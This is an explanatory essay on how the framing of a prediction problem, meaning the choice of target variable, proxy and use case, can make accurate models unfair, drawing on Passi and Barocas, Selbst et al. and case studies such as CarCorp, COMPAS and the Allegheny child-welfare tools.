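# Matching a model to the question it is used to answer: how wrong problem framing produces unfair outcomes

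## How a model can be accurate and still answer the wrong question

A predictive model is software that estimates something unknown about a person from facts an institution already holds. Employers use these estimates to sort job applicants, and courts use them to judge how risky it would be to release a defendant. Hospitals and welfare agencies use similar models. Much of the debate over whether these models treat people fairly is about how often the finished model is wrong, and for whom. But someone first had to decide what the model should predict. Researchers call this step problem formulation, which means turning a practical goal into a task on which developers can train a model. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and concluded that a project's fairness often depends as much on this step as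 on any property of the resulting model.

Most of the models at issue are built with supervised learning. Developers start with records of past cases whose results they already know. Each record contains facts about a person, called features, and a target variable, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the recorded target values. Developers then test the model on records they held back from training. When they call it accurate, they mean only that its predictions came close to the recorded targets in those cases. A model that predicts next year's sales very well is therefore accurate about sales, even if its owner wanted to know something else.

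### From goal to outcome

Several steps lie between an institution's goal and what finally happens to a person:

goal → construct → target variable → score → decision rule → action → outcome

In an example expanded slightly from Passi and Barocas, an employer's goal is a sales staff that customers enjoy dealing with and buy from. The construct is the quality the employer hopes to find in each applicant, being a "good" or personable salesperson. A construct is what the decision is really about, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The firm has no record of how personable its past employees were and no agreed way of making one, but it does have sales figures. The developers therefore use first-year sales as the target variable, and sales become a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The trained model gives each applicant a score, which is a prediction of that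 person's sales. A decision rule turns scores into actions, for instance by inviting everyone above a cut-off to an interview. The outcome is how those people and the firm fare afterwards.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a model f that takes a person's features X and returns a prediction Ŷ = f(X) of the target Y. The simplest decision rule sets the decision D to 1 (interview) if Ŷ is above a cut-off τ, and to 0 otherwise. Baumann gives job performance as one example of Y, but an actual personnel database is unlikely to have a column for it. The developers have to choose from what the database does record, such as sales, salary or a manager's rating.

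Each measure of employee quality defines a good employee differently. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, considers a firm that uses average salary over the last three years. A model built on that measure would treat existing gender and racial pay gaps as differences in quality. Past hiring decisions are another common choice, but they can reflect old prejudices. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites the Amazon recruiting model that marked down applications from women's colleges. Sales figures may be a better measure than either, but they still depend on which territory a salesperson got and which customers a manager passed along.

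Developers often choose a target because data for it are easy to get. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, calls this a "target of convenience". The chapter explains that the choice matters so much because the target has to capture every aim when an algorithm sets the weights, whereas a committee writing hiring criteria by hand can debate each criterion and make room for several aims. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms in the research literature on fairness result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. On their account, people miss the mismatch because they talk as though the construct and the measure were the same thing.

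### Intent without mind-reading

A use case is the decision an institution wants help with. Its intent consists of the question that needs an answer, the people the question is about, and the action that will follow. A model's intent has the same three parts, and an outsider can look them up without guessing at anyone's state of mind. The target variable gives the question, the training records show which people it covers, and the design documents state the action its builders planned for.

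The sales firm wants to know which of this year's applicants would be good at selling for it, so that it can interview the best twenty. The model instead predicts how much a person with given features would sell in a first year, based on people the firm has already hired. The action may be the same, but the question has shifted from ability to revenue, and the population from applicants to past employees. This gap can exist without anyone intending harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, a software package for assessing models, similarly defines unfairness by its effect on people rather than by intent such as prejudice.

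Statisticians use the word "validity" for the fit between a model and the question it is used to answer. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) defines validity as whether a model meets its intended purpose and stresses that high predictive accuracy does not guarantee it.

### Mismatch at conception and mismatch by repurposing

The gap can open at two points. It can exist from conception because the target never matched the construct, as with the sales model. Coston describes another such case at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on what the claimant knew and meant, which is hard to establish, so the department's model instead predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, treating honest mistakes the same as lies. Independent investigators later found that the model made systematically more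 errors for some groups, defined by characteristics including disability and age. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "target misalignment" for this sort of gap between what people meant to predict and what the algorithm predicts.

A mismatch by repurposing arises later, when an institution takes a model that suited one decision and uses it for another. Suppose the firm had built its sales forecast to plan next year's budget, for which sales are the right target. The personnel department then uses the scores to decide whom to promote to manager. The model's test results still hold, but they measure how accurately it predicts sales, while the department needs to know who would be a good manager. Nevada also repurposed a model when it allocated school funding using a score that predicted which pupils would graduate.

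In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) named part of this problem "deployment bias", a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people actually use it. Their example is a risk assessment tool that predicts whether a person will commit a future crime, which courts then use "off-label" to help decide the length of a sentence. The likelihood of reoffending is one consideration in sentencing, but it differs from how much punishment someone deserves.

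The term overlaps only partly with repurposing. It also covers cases where a model is used as planned but a judge or caseworker reads the score in a way the designers did not foresee. It excludes mismatches at conception, which Suresh and Guttag mostly classify as measurement bias. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) introduce a more recent label, "use-case bias", in *The Gold in Bias*. They imagine a filter trained to spot toxic comments on public forums, which it does well. A company then installs it in a private messaging app, where it flags sarcasm and slang between friends.

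When a mismatch arises determines who could have caught it. If it arises at conception, developers can catch it while they are choosing the target. If it arises when a model is repurposed, the developers may have done everything right, and whoever proposes the new use is best placed to notice the problem. One system can have both mismatches. A crime-risk tool trained on arrests already relies on a doubtful proxy for crime before any court repurposes it for sentencing.

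### Missing data, misuse and bad goals

Collecting more data can help when the training data leave some group out, which is the most common complaint about predictive models, but it doesn't fix errors in how the data were measured. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, collects many more pictures of women, and sees the results for women improve. Her colleague has a model trained on people's ratings of job candidates, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the problem is in how the raters turned a candidate's actual ability into a number. If they undervalued women, more ratings from the same source will undervalue them too.

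Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the model answers the question its owner had in mind. An employer could choose a target because it tracks race or gender. Passi and Barocas point out that this would be disparate treatment, the American legal term for intentional discrimination, though it would be hard to prove if the target looked neutral.

A model can also openly serve an objectionable goal and fit that goal well. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote an example in which a $20,000 scholarship that would cover full tuition for one needy student is instead split into four smaller awards to wealthier students who pay the rest of their tuition. Over four years, this leaves the university $240,000 better off. The model's target fits the university's goal, so anyone who dislikes the result should be arguing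 about the goal.

When a model's target doesn't fit the institution's stated purpose, it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether this was an honest mistake or a cynical choice. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that a target that looks like a blunder may have matched what the institution really wanted, such as lower costs. An operational definition of intent compares the model only with the stated purpose, so it can't distinguish the two. That seems tolerable, since in either case the institution has to change the model or defend the purpose it was actually pursuing.

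### What fairness measures can detect

People who check models for fairness mostly compare statistics between groups. Suppose the sales firm tests its model on 200 past employees, 100 in each of two groups. The target is whether a person met the first-year sales quota, and the model gives each person a high or low score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Received a high score | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
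| Met quota, among high scorers | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Met quota, among low scorers | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Scored low, among those who met quota | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Scored high, among those who missed quota | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Able sellers, among low scorers | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Scored low, among able sellers | 10 of 50 | 25 of 70 |

The model passes three fairness tests. The simplest checks for a group disparity in who gets high scores, and there is none because half of each group does. In both groups, 20% of people who met the quota got a low score (the false negative rate), and 20% of those who missed it got a high score (the false positive rate). The model is also calibrated, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome on the target variable, whichever group they belong to. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers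 met the quota.

Suppose the firm had given 20 capable people in group B poor territories, and they missed the quota only for that reason. Everyone else's sales reflected their ability. The last two rows use ability instead of sales. Half of group B's low scorers are capable sellers, compared with a fifth of group A's. A capable seller has a 36% chance of a low score in group B and a 20% chance in group A. Zhang and Coston describe the same pattern in a healthcare algorithm that predicted spending instead of need.

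None of the standard checks could have found this, because none of them tests whether the label is the right one. Fairlearn defines equal error rates using a "true label", Y, which in practice is whatever the developers recorded. Calibration also relies on Y. A comparison of who gets high scores doesn't use Y, so it can't test Y either.

In real data, the measures often conflict. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Yet COMPAS was calibrated, as Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, and calibration may be incompatible with equal error rates. A long academic dispute followed over which measure should count. But Jacobs and Wallach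 report that COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Choosing either measure would not settle how well arrests reflect crimes, or whether they do so equally well for both groups.

Passi and Barocas help clarify which problems the measures can catch. If a target tracks a quality that is more common in one group, the rates of high scores will usually differ between groups. If the target is harder to predict for one group, the error rates will show it. But if the records understate one group's results, as the sales figures did for group B, the problem stays hidden because the test records contain it as much as the training records do. In that situation, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes."

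Finding such a fault takes evidence from outside the target, which is harder to get in some cases than in others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that institutions could measure but don't, for practical reasons, such as detailed health needs. The remedy also differs from the one for unequal error rates, where developers often retrain the model under a constraint that narrows the difference. Coston argues that when a model lacks validity, developers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, and possibly whether prediction suits the task at all. In the sales example, such a constraint would change nothing because the measured error rates already match.

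Narayanan writes that bias audits have become standard practice in the hiring software industry and that vendors use them as a selling point. But as far as he was aware, no vendor had opened its product to an independent audit of whether it predicts job performance. When outsiders tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, it scored the same recording of a candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

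## Stating the decision before choosing a prediction

Developers can check whether a target fits a decision only if someone has stated the decision. Many projects start instead from whatever data the institution already holds. It is safer to write a short statement of the use case before looking for a target. The statement should give the purpose of the decision, the actions staff can take, who would be harmed by each kind of error, and what would happen without a model.

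*Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, Data Science for Social Good's guide to planning public-interest data projects, follows a similar order: goals, the actions the project will inform, data, and then analysis. A worksheet from UChicago DSSG adds that analysis is a way of using data to inform actions and is never the goal of a project.

The statement should include the actions because a score is useful only if it can change what somebody does. The actions also affect what the model should predict because, as Zhang and Coston note, a person's risk under an institution's past decisions can differ from their risk under a different decision.

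The two kinds of error often harm different people. The sales firm loses an hour if it interviews someone who turns out to be a poor seller, but if it turns away a good one, the applicant misses out on a job and the firm probably never finds out. A firm that counts only the errors it can see will therefore tend to set its cut-off too high.

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) call the comparison with having no model a "viability assessment". The institution first considers whether a model would improve on how it makes the decision now, and then whether it has the data, expertise and budget to build one. Deciding not to build a model is easiest at this stage. Black and colleagues found little published work on how any organisation had reached that decision.

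Even people with technical training find the first step difficult. Black and colleagues report a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students formed teams, picked a field such as lending or policing, and had half an hour to describe a predictive task and what might go wrong with it. The finance team proposed to assess "creditworthiness", which isn't a well-defined target. The organ transplant team disagreed about whether the task was to decide who should receive an organ or to predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model built for the second task would learn the hospital's past choices, so the hospital couldn't use it to check whether those choices were right. A half-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence about professional practice, but Black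 and colleagues say the result matches their experience with practitioners in public policy.

### Logging each substitution

Once the statement is written, developers start replacing parts of it with things they can measure. They can keep a log of these substitutions, recording what they replaced, what they used instead, why, and what the substitute leaves out. The log shows which proxies to test, though it can't show whether they are valid. Developers need to record each substitution when they make it. Passi and Barocas quote a 2017 white paper, co-written by Barocas, which observes that teams make many of these choices early and quickly, before they know whether the project will work, and rarely go back to them.

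Their own fieldwork shows how the choices accumulate. From June to November 2017, one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, conducting more than 50 interviews and taking over 400 pages of notes. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected details from people who wanted a car loan but had poor or limited credit histories, and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

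CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The business team disagreed about what "better" meant. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the car that person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean financeability, or how likely the person was to get a car loan. But dealers had different approval processes, and one might reject a person another would finance, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve it.

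To train a matching model, the data scientists needed records of past approvals. Few dealers shared them, because CarCorp had little to offer in return. The data scientists knew that credit scores weighed heavily in approvals, so they turned to those instead. But American law barred CarCorp from obtaining anyone's exact score without consent, and people had no reason to consent because CarCorp did not lend money. CarCorp had only score ranges, for about a tenth of its leads, and the data scientists hoped to predict the ranges for the rest.

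Even the ranges were awkward. One supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the analysts reduced the whole problem to whether someone was above or below 500. A log of the project, reconstructed from Passi and Barocas's account, might look like this:

| Replaced | With | What forced the change | What dropped out |
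|---|---|---|---|
| Lead quality | Financeability | Staff disagreed about quality but agreed that good leads brought dealers business | Other ideas of quality, such as having the right car in stock |
| Financeability | Approval by a particular dealer | Each dealer had its own approval process | Any standard of financeability apart from dealers' own habits |
| Dealer approval | Credit score range | Few dealers shared their decisions | Differences between dealers |
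| Credit score range | Score above 500 | Suppliers' ranges overlapped | The difference between a score of 310 and one of 490 |

The last substitution simplified the task, but it still wasn't feasible. The 476–525 range straddled the cut-off, and the models sorted the people in it only slightly better than chance. The data scientist tried free tax statistics by zip code, which didn't help. CarCorp could have bought data from Experian, a credit bureau, but he couldn't tell whether the data would be useful before buying it, and the team decided not to buy it. The project stopped two months later.

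The data scientist blamed the data, but a business analyst thought the problem itself was hard because everyone in the pool had trouble getting credit, for thousands of reasons that no dataset captured. Passi and Barocas point out that the analyst was now explaining why it was hard to separate scores around 500, and no longer mentioned the original difficulty of saying what made a lead good.

With a log, someone might have returned to an earlier step and tried an alternative. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) recommends that planning tools help teams set out several formulations of one goal side by side, with the data each would need. Its example is reducing "churn", the rate at which customers leave. CarCorp had the same underlying goal, and could have tried to predict which dealers were about to cancel. That prediction would have depended on its own sales records instead of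 strangers' credit scores, though it might have failed for other reasons.

The substitutions also changed who stood to get a loan. Under the matching version, most people would have had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the 500 cut-off, people the model placed below it might never have reached a dealer at all, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. But a matching model would also have learned any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals, while a common cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't say which version is fairer, but they report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either. A step that analysts took to tidy up overlapping ranges would have determined who was offered credit, and nobody was treating it as that kind of choice.

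This case is one project at one company. Passi and Barocas chose it because the reformulation was unusually visible, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects. CarCorp never used the model, so no one has measured its effects on borrowers. It is also unclear how much difference documentation would have made. Black and colleagues knew of no guidelines for scoping a project that anyone had evaluated in practice.

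### What gives way when data are scarce

CarCorp's difficulties seem to be common. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants first described how they had chosen a target in a past project. They then received a list of available data and had to pick a target for a hypothetical model, such as one to flag pupils who were "academically at-risk". The interviewer then showed them how well models predicted each candidate target and asked them to reconsider.

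"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. Participants rarely defined a construct and then collected data to measure it. They started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, weighing five criteria:

- validity
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability, or how easily the formulation carries over to other places, such as another clinic
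- the resources needed to build and maintain it

Participants often accepted flaws in a model's validity to make it simpler or cheaper, particularly when they thought little was at stake. But several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. (AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants treated the two criteria differently because performance comes as a single number, while assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence.

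When a target fell short, participants changed it using one of five strategies. "Piggybacking" means borrowing a formulation from an earlier project. One participant proposed predicting whether applicants would earn a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. "Composing" means combining several outcomes. Another participant measured "academic work ethic" by comparing students' grades with the grades their test scores would predict. "Refining" means adjusting a definition gradually. A participant working on animal diseases refined a definition with a vet over 20 to 30 rounds, and settled for one that still mislabelled about 10% of cases.

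"Bridging" means using an easily obtained measure in place of a trusted but scarce one, and checking it against the trusted one wherever both exist. A participant at an online tutoring company estimated pupils' reading ability from their work in an early lesson, then compared the estimates with test scores from the few schools that had supplied them. This is a fairly careful way to use a proxy, because the team can check its target against outside evidence.

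"Swapping" means replacing one outcome with another, as CarCorp did, and it is where validity is most easily lost. One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood and other biological markers already in the data. Those markers were so close to the definition of the kidney outcome that the model may not have found much real signal. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, and said a clinical model would need a stricter standard. That seems reasonable, but data scientists often reuse earlier work, so someone could use the same target in a clinical model without knowing about the compromise.

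Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a requirement over successive rounds "standard erosion", and they saw evidence of it in several projects. Each change can be sensible when the team compares it only with the previous version. A log lets the team compare the latest target with the original construct.

One participant did stop work on a project, which was meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately, but the participant then noticed that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic planned to use the model on everyone who came in. The team couldn't find a workaround and dropped the project. The participant learned only afterwards of an established method in medical statistics that Guerdan and colleagues think would have suited the problem. A written statement of which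 people the decision covers might have exposed this flaw, whereas no accuracy score on the existing records would have.

Some researchers want data scientists to preregister their work, which means fixing the formulation before they train a model. Guerdan and colleagues object that this would be like "blindfolding the bricoleur", since people often learn what their data can support only by working with them. They propose that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the outset and leave the target free to change. A decision statement is compatible with this proposal because it fixes the purpose, the people and the actions while developers try out targets. If the data seem better suited to a different purpose, the institution has to decide whether to adopt it.

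Guerdan and colleagues conducted fifteen interviews with participants recruited through their own professional networks. The interviews relied on participants' memories, and most of the examples come from experienced people. This evidence can show that standards erode, but not how often.

### Comparing required and realistic performance

A decision statement also lets developers estimate, before building anything, how good a model would have to be. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. It defines an "AI mismatch" as a gap between the performance a task requires and the performance a model can realistically deliver. This gap differs from the one between a target and a construct, but the two are related because the paper defines performance as how well a model does the job people need done. A model that predicts the wrong thing very accurately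 therefore performs badly.

They began with 774 cases. Of these, 261 involved harm and came from two public databases of AI incidents and from earlier research. Another 64 were widely used applications such as voice assistants, and 449 were industry case studies. They excluded deliberate misuse. Five researchers labelled possible causes of failure in each case, then met weekly for 12 months to sort the labels into seven factors. Each factor became a three-by-three matrix, with a different quantity on each axis and colours marking the risky combinations.

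| Matrix | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Performance the team expects | Minimum performance that would be useful |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups | Importance of avoiding a gap |
| Cost of errors | Performance the team expects | Severity of an error's consequences |
| Data quality | Actual quality of the data | Task's tolerance for poor data |
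| Model unobservables | Importance of factors missing from the data | Their likely effect on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors | Tolerance for errors in the output |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easily people can spot errors | Effort needed to deal with them |

A team first writes down the action the system will support, what the model will infer and what data it will learn from. It then places the idea in the first three matrices, the main ones, and uses the other four where it is unsure. If the idea falls in a risky cell, the team looks for a change that would move it out.

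One of their case studies compares two tools from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and a score above a threshold makes an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor overrides it. Hello Baby predicts whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three, and the county uses it to offer families voluntary support. The two tools predict nearly the same event from the same kind of public records.

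Saxena and colleagues rate the performance the hotline tool would need as excellent, because a false positive can contribute to separating a family without cause and a false negative can leave a child in danger. The available records are sparse, often out of date, and over-represent poor and minority families. A change in state law at the end of 2014 required more people to report suspected abuse, which made the records inconsistent over time. The tool also predicts outcomes years ahead, while hotline staff have to judge whether a child is safe now, often from information that nobody enters in a database. Excellent performance is therefore unlikely, which puts the tool in a high-risk cell.

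Hello Baby has the same weaknesses in its data, but its errors do less harm. A false positive means a family gets an offer it doesn't need and can refuse. A false negative means a family misses the targeted offer, though the county also provides basic services to everyone. Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate performance is enough. Since the predictions are so alike, the difference in risk comes almost entirely from the action, which a team that began by choosing a target might not have discussed. The favourable rating also depends on the county using the Hello Baby score only to offer help, because an error would harm a family much more if investigators could see the score.

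The case against the hotline tool is incomplete. When Saxena and colleagues rated their cases, they considered whether each system added risk to the existing situation, but the Allegheny comparison includes no figures for how often hotline staff made mistakes without the tool. If they made many, a mediocre model might still have been an improvement.

The method has had little testing. Saxena and colleagues applied it to six systems, in three pairs, whose results were already known. About 20 academic researchers, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback on the matrices, but the study did not test them with a team planning a new system. It is easy to put a controversial tool in a red cell in hindsight, but an optimistic team could have put it in a safer one, since "moderate" and "excellent" have no numerical definitions. Saxena and colleagues left the levels open so that teams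 could adapt them to their own setting. For now, the matrices are best used as a guide to discussion.

### Where the ethical fault arises

A university that splits one needy student's scholarship among four wealthier students is practising "financial-aid leveraging", which means spending the aid budget to attract the most desirable students for the least money. Passi and Barocas cite reporting that the practice has increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones. They use this example to set out a disagreement about where the ethical fault in such a system arises.

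Jack Cook, one of the writers Passi and Barocas quote, locates the problem in the goal. He argues that the same techniques would have produced different results if a university had instead looked for the most diverse group of students that would reach a certain graduation rate. Peter Danielson, whom they also quote, puts more weight on the tools, arguing that data mining can lead universities to think about admissions in ways they otherwise might not have. Passi and Barocas accept that both could be true but find the combination "strangely unhelpful" because it skips the work between the goal and the tools, where people decide how to measure a good student and how to trade that off against cost and diversity. They think people settle many of the ethical questions during that work, as they negotiate between the goal and the tools.

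The history gives Cook some support. According to Alonso (2026), in *3 Takeaways on Enrollment Management*, strategic enrolment management, the wider field that includes aid leveraging, is 50 years old, so it began around 1976. Passi and Barocas date the first workshops of the research field behind data mining to 1989. Universities were therefore treating enrolment as a strategic problem well before they had the tools that worry Danielson. This doesn't show when they began tailoring discounts to individual applicants, which depends on prediction. A university may have wanted more revenue for decades without being able to estimate what each family would pay, so the tools probably did more to make the goal achievable than to create it.

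Passi and Barocas's account fits the car-finance project better than it fits aid leveraging. CarCorp's stated goal barely changed, but each formulation of the problem would have excluded different people. In aid leveraging, the analysts' choice of target has less effect on who benefits, because a university that wants the most tuition for each dollar of aid will tend to favour families who can pay.

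The fault can therefore arise at different points in different projects, and where it arises affects who can fix it. A reader of a substitution log can trace an objection back to the earliest entry it applies to. At CarCorp, the complaint that people with scores below 500 would never reach a dealer traces back to the credit-score entries, so the project team could have dealt with it by choosing another formulation. With aid leveraging, the complaint applies to the purpose at the top of the page. Analysts can raise it, but only the university's leadership can change what the aid budget is for.

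## Deciding which people and institutions count as part of the system

A decision statement names the people who will act on a score, but developers still have to decide whether the system they design and test includes those people or ends at the model's output. The limit they choose is called the abstraction boundary. Developers rarely test what lies outside it, so they can miss a fault there however carefully they check the model.

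Computer science students learn early about abstraction, which means treating a component as a black box described only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate. Anyone can then use the component without knowing how it works inside or where its inputs came from. Machine learning relies heavily on abstraction. The same training code can predict loan defaults or missed court dates because in both cases it receives a table of features and a column of outcomes.

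Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that developers can't handle fairness by looking only at a model's inputs and outputs, though they can measure its accuracy that way. Fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment, and a model is only one component of those. They call such a system sociotechnical, meaning that it combines people and technology and needs both in order to work as intended.

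### Three frames for the same court

Developers can draw the system's boundary in three places, which Selbst and colleagues call frames. The algorithmic frame contains only the model, and developers ask how well its outputs match the labels in the data. The data frame also includes the features and labels, so developers can question them. They might remove bias from the training records or require equal error rates across groups. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

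American pretrial hearings show the difference between the frames. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return, has to pay bail, or stays in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime before trial. In the algorithmic frame, developers ask how accurately the score predicts missed hearings. In the data frame, they ask whether it is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. In the sociotechnical frame, they ask who ends up in jail, which is what matters to a defendant.

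### The framing trap

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that developers fall into when they abstract away too much. One of these, the framing trap, is a failure to model the whole system over which a fairness claim is supposed to hold. Pretrial tools have this problem because judges usually receive the score as advice. Some judges defer to it, some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for one kind of defendant than another.

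The invented figures below describe a tool that flags the same share of two groups for detention.

| Invented figures, per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags for detention | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged, but the judge releases | 8 | 2 |
| Not flagged, but the judge detains | 2 | 8 |
| Detained in the end | 24 | 36 |
| Judge follows the tool | 90 | 90 |

At its cut-off, the tool treats the two groups identically. Judges follow it in 90% of cases in both groups, so an auditor who checked only how often they overrode it would also find nothing wrong. But judges mostly override it to release people in group A and to detain people in group B. As a result, the share of people jailed differs by 12 percentage points between the groups.

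Even random overrides can weaken a fairness guarantee. Suppose a tool recommends detention at the same rate for groups A and B, but judges used to detain group B at a rate 20 percentage points higher than group A. If judges now set the tool aside in a random 30% of cases and decide those as before, the overall gap would be 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points.

A project has probably fallen into this trap if its staff can report the model's error rates for each group but nobody can report each group's detention rate.

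### Portability and formalism

Programmers learn to value code they can reuse anywhere. In machine learning, they sort problems by type, so predicting a loan default and predicting a missed hearing are both "binary classification". The portability trap is moving a solution from one social setting to another without checking whether it still suits the people there, as Nevada did with its graduation score.

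Methods for making models fair depend on assumptions. Selbst and colleagues note that one method might assume the data are close to the truth, while another might assume the groups are really alike, so that any difference in the data must be an error. The second assumption might be sensible for manager ratings from a prejudiced firm, but in a model that predicts a disease, it could erase a real difference in who needs treatment. Even two courts in the same field can differ enough that a tool built for one doesn't work well in the other. One warning sign is software advertised as "fair" without naming a decision or an institution. Another is a team that adapts a model to a new court by changing only the data file.

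The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues point out that fairness often depends on procedure. An American employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but could lawfully fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is identical. Under American regulators' "80% rule", a hiring test looks suspect if one group passes at less than four fifths of another group's rate. Developers have turned this ratio into a fairness measure, but in law it is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can answer that an equally effective and less discriminatory test exists.

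Fairness also depends on context. An employer screening résumés may worry most about false negatives, but a pretrial court may care more about equalising false positives across groups, because a false positive can keep someone in jail. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) adds that the technical literature treats both sexism and anti-Black racism as "group fairness" problems, although different laws and social processes have sustained them.

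Enforcing a fairness formula can even hurt the people developers want to protect. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) give the example of a lender in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* If the lender equalised approval rates by approving more people in one group who would default, the fairness measure would improve, but the loans would harm those people.

A team is likely to be in the formalism trap when it stops discussing fairness as soon as the model satisfies the chosen measure, and when people who think a score is wrong have no way to contest it. Selbst and colleagues want developers to keep using mathematics, but to let the social setting determine which measure they use and to let people reopen that choice when laws or values change.

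### Ripple effects and solutionism

A new tool can also change the institution around it, and failing to anticipate this is called the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues mention two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already struggling over authority, and that struggle extended to who could run the scanners and interpret the images. Judges, clerks and technical staff might argue over a risk score in the same way.

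The people being scored can react too. The questionnaire behind COMPAS, the reoffending tool, asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess why a court wants to know have a reason to lie, and a model trained on honest answers would then score them wrongly. A tool can also change an institution's priorities. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of criminal punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone might be, and courts may give more weight to preventing danger simply because it comes with a number. Signs of a ripple effect include answers that become steadily more favourable after launch, and decision-makers who start to cite the score in writing where they used to give other reasons.

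Solutionism is the assumption that the best answer to a problem must involve technology. Developers who start with a model and gradually add context may never ask whether anyone should build it. In the pretrial case, a state that wants fewer people in jail could presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent crime, which requires no prediction. Selbst and colleagues are most doubtful about building a model when people still disagree about what would be fair, or when the setting is too complicated to model.

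This trap is easy to spot in a planning document because every option listed is a model. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching chapter on the traps, gives the example of a shop that could spend months on a computer vision system to estimate the size of each item it sells, or could ask whoever lists the item to type in the dimensions.

*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) describes calls from the humanities for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether some technologies should exist at all. This position is broader than that of Selbst and colleagues, because they accept that a risk tool might be the best option.

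### Designing the people's part as well

Selbst and colleagues take their main remedy from the sociologist John Law, who used the term "heterogeneous engineering" for planning what people will do alongside what machines will do. A mobile phone needs a battery and a radio, but it also needs a network company, a regulator and an agreed technical standard. If an engineer ignored all of those, even a perfectly built handset could be unable to make calls.

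"User scripts" are the assumptions a designer builds into a product about who will use it and how. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. Their engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity. The designers of a risk score may likewise assume that a judge will read the score, give it moderate weight, and treat it the same way for every defendant.

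Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse, so the first step is to ask whether the court needs a tool. The developers should compare the tool with the judges' current decisions and with policies that need no prediction. Sometimes the law already requires a risk tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

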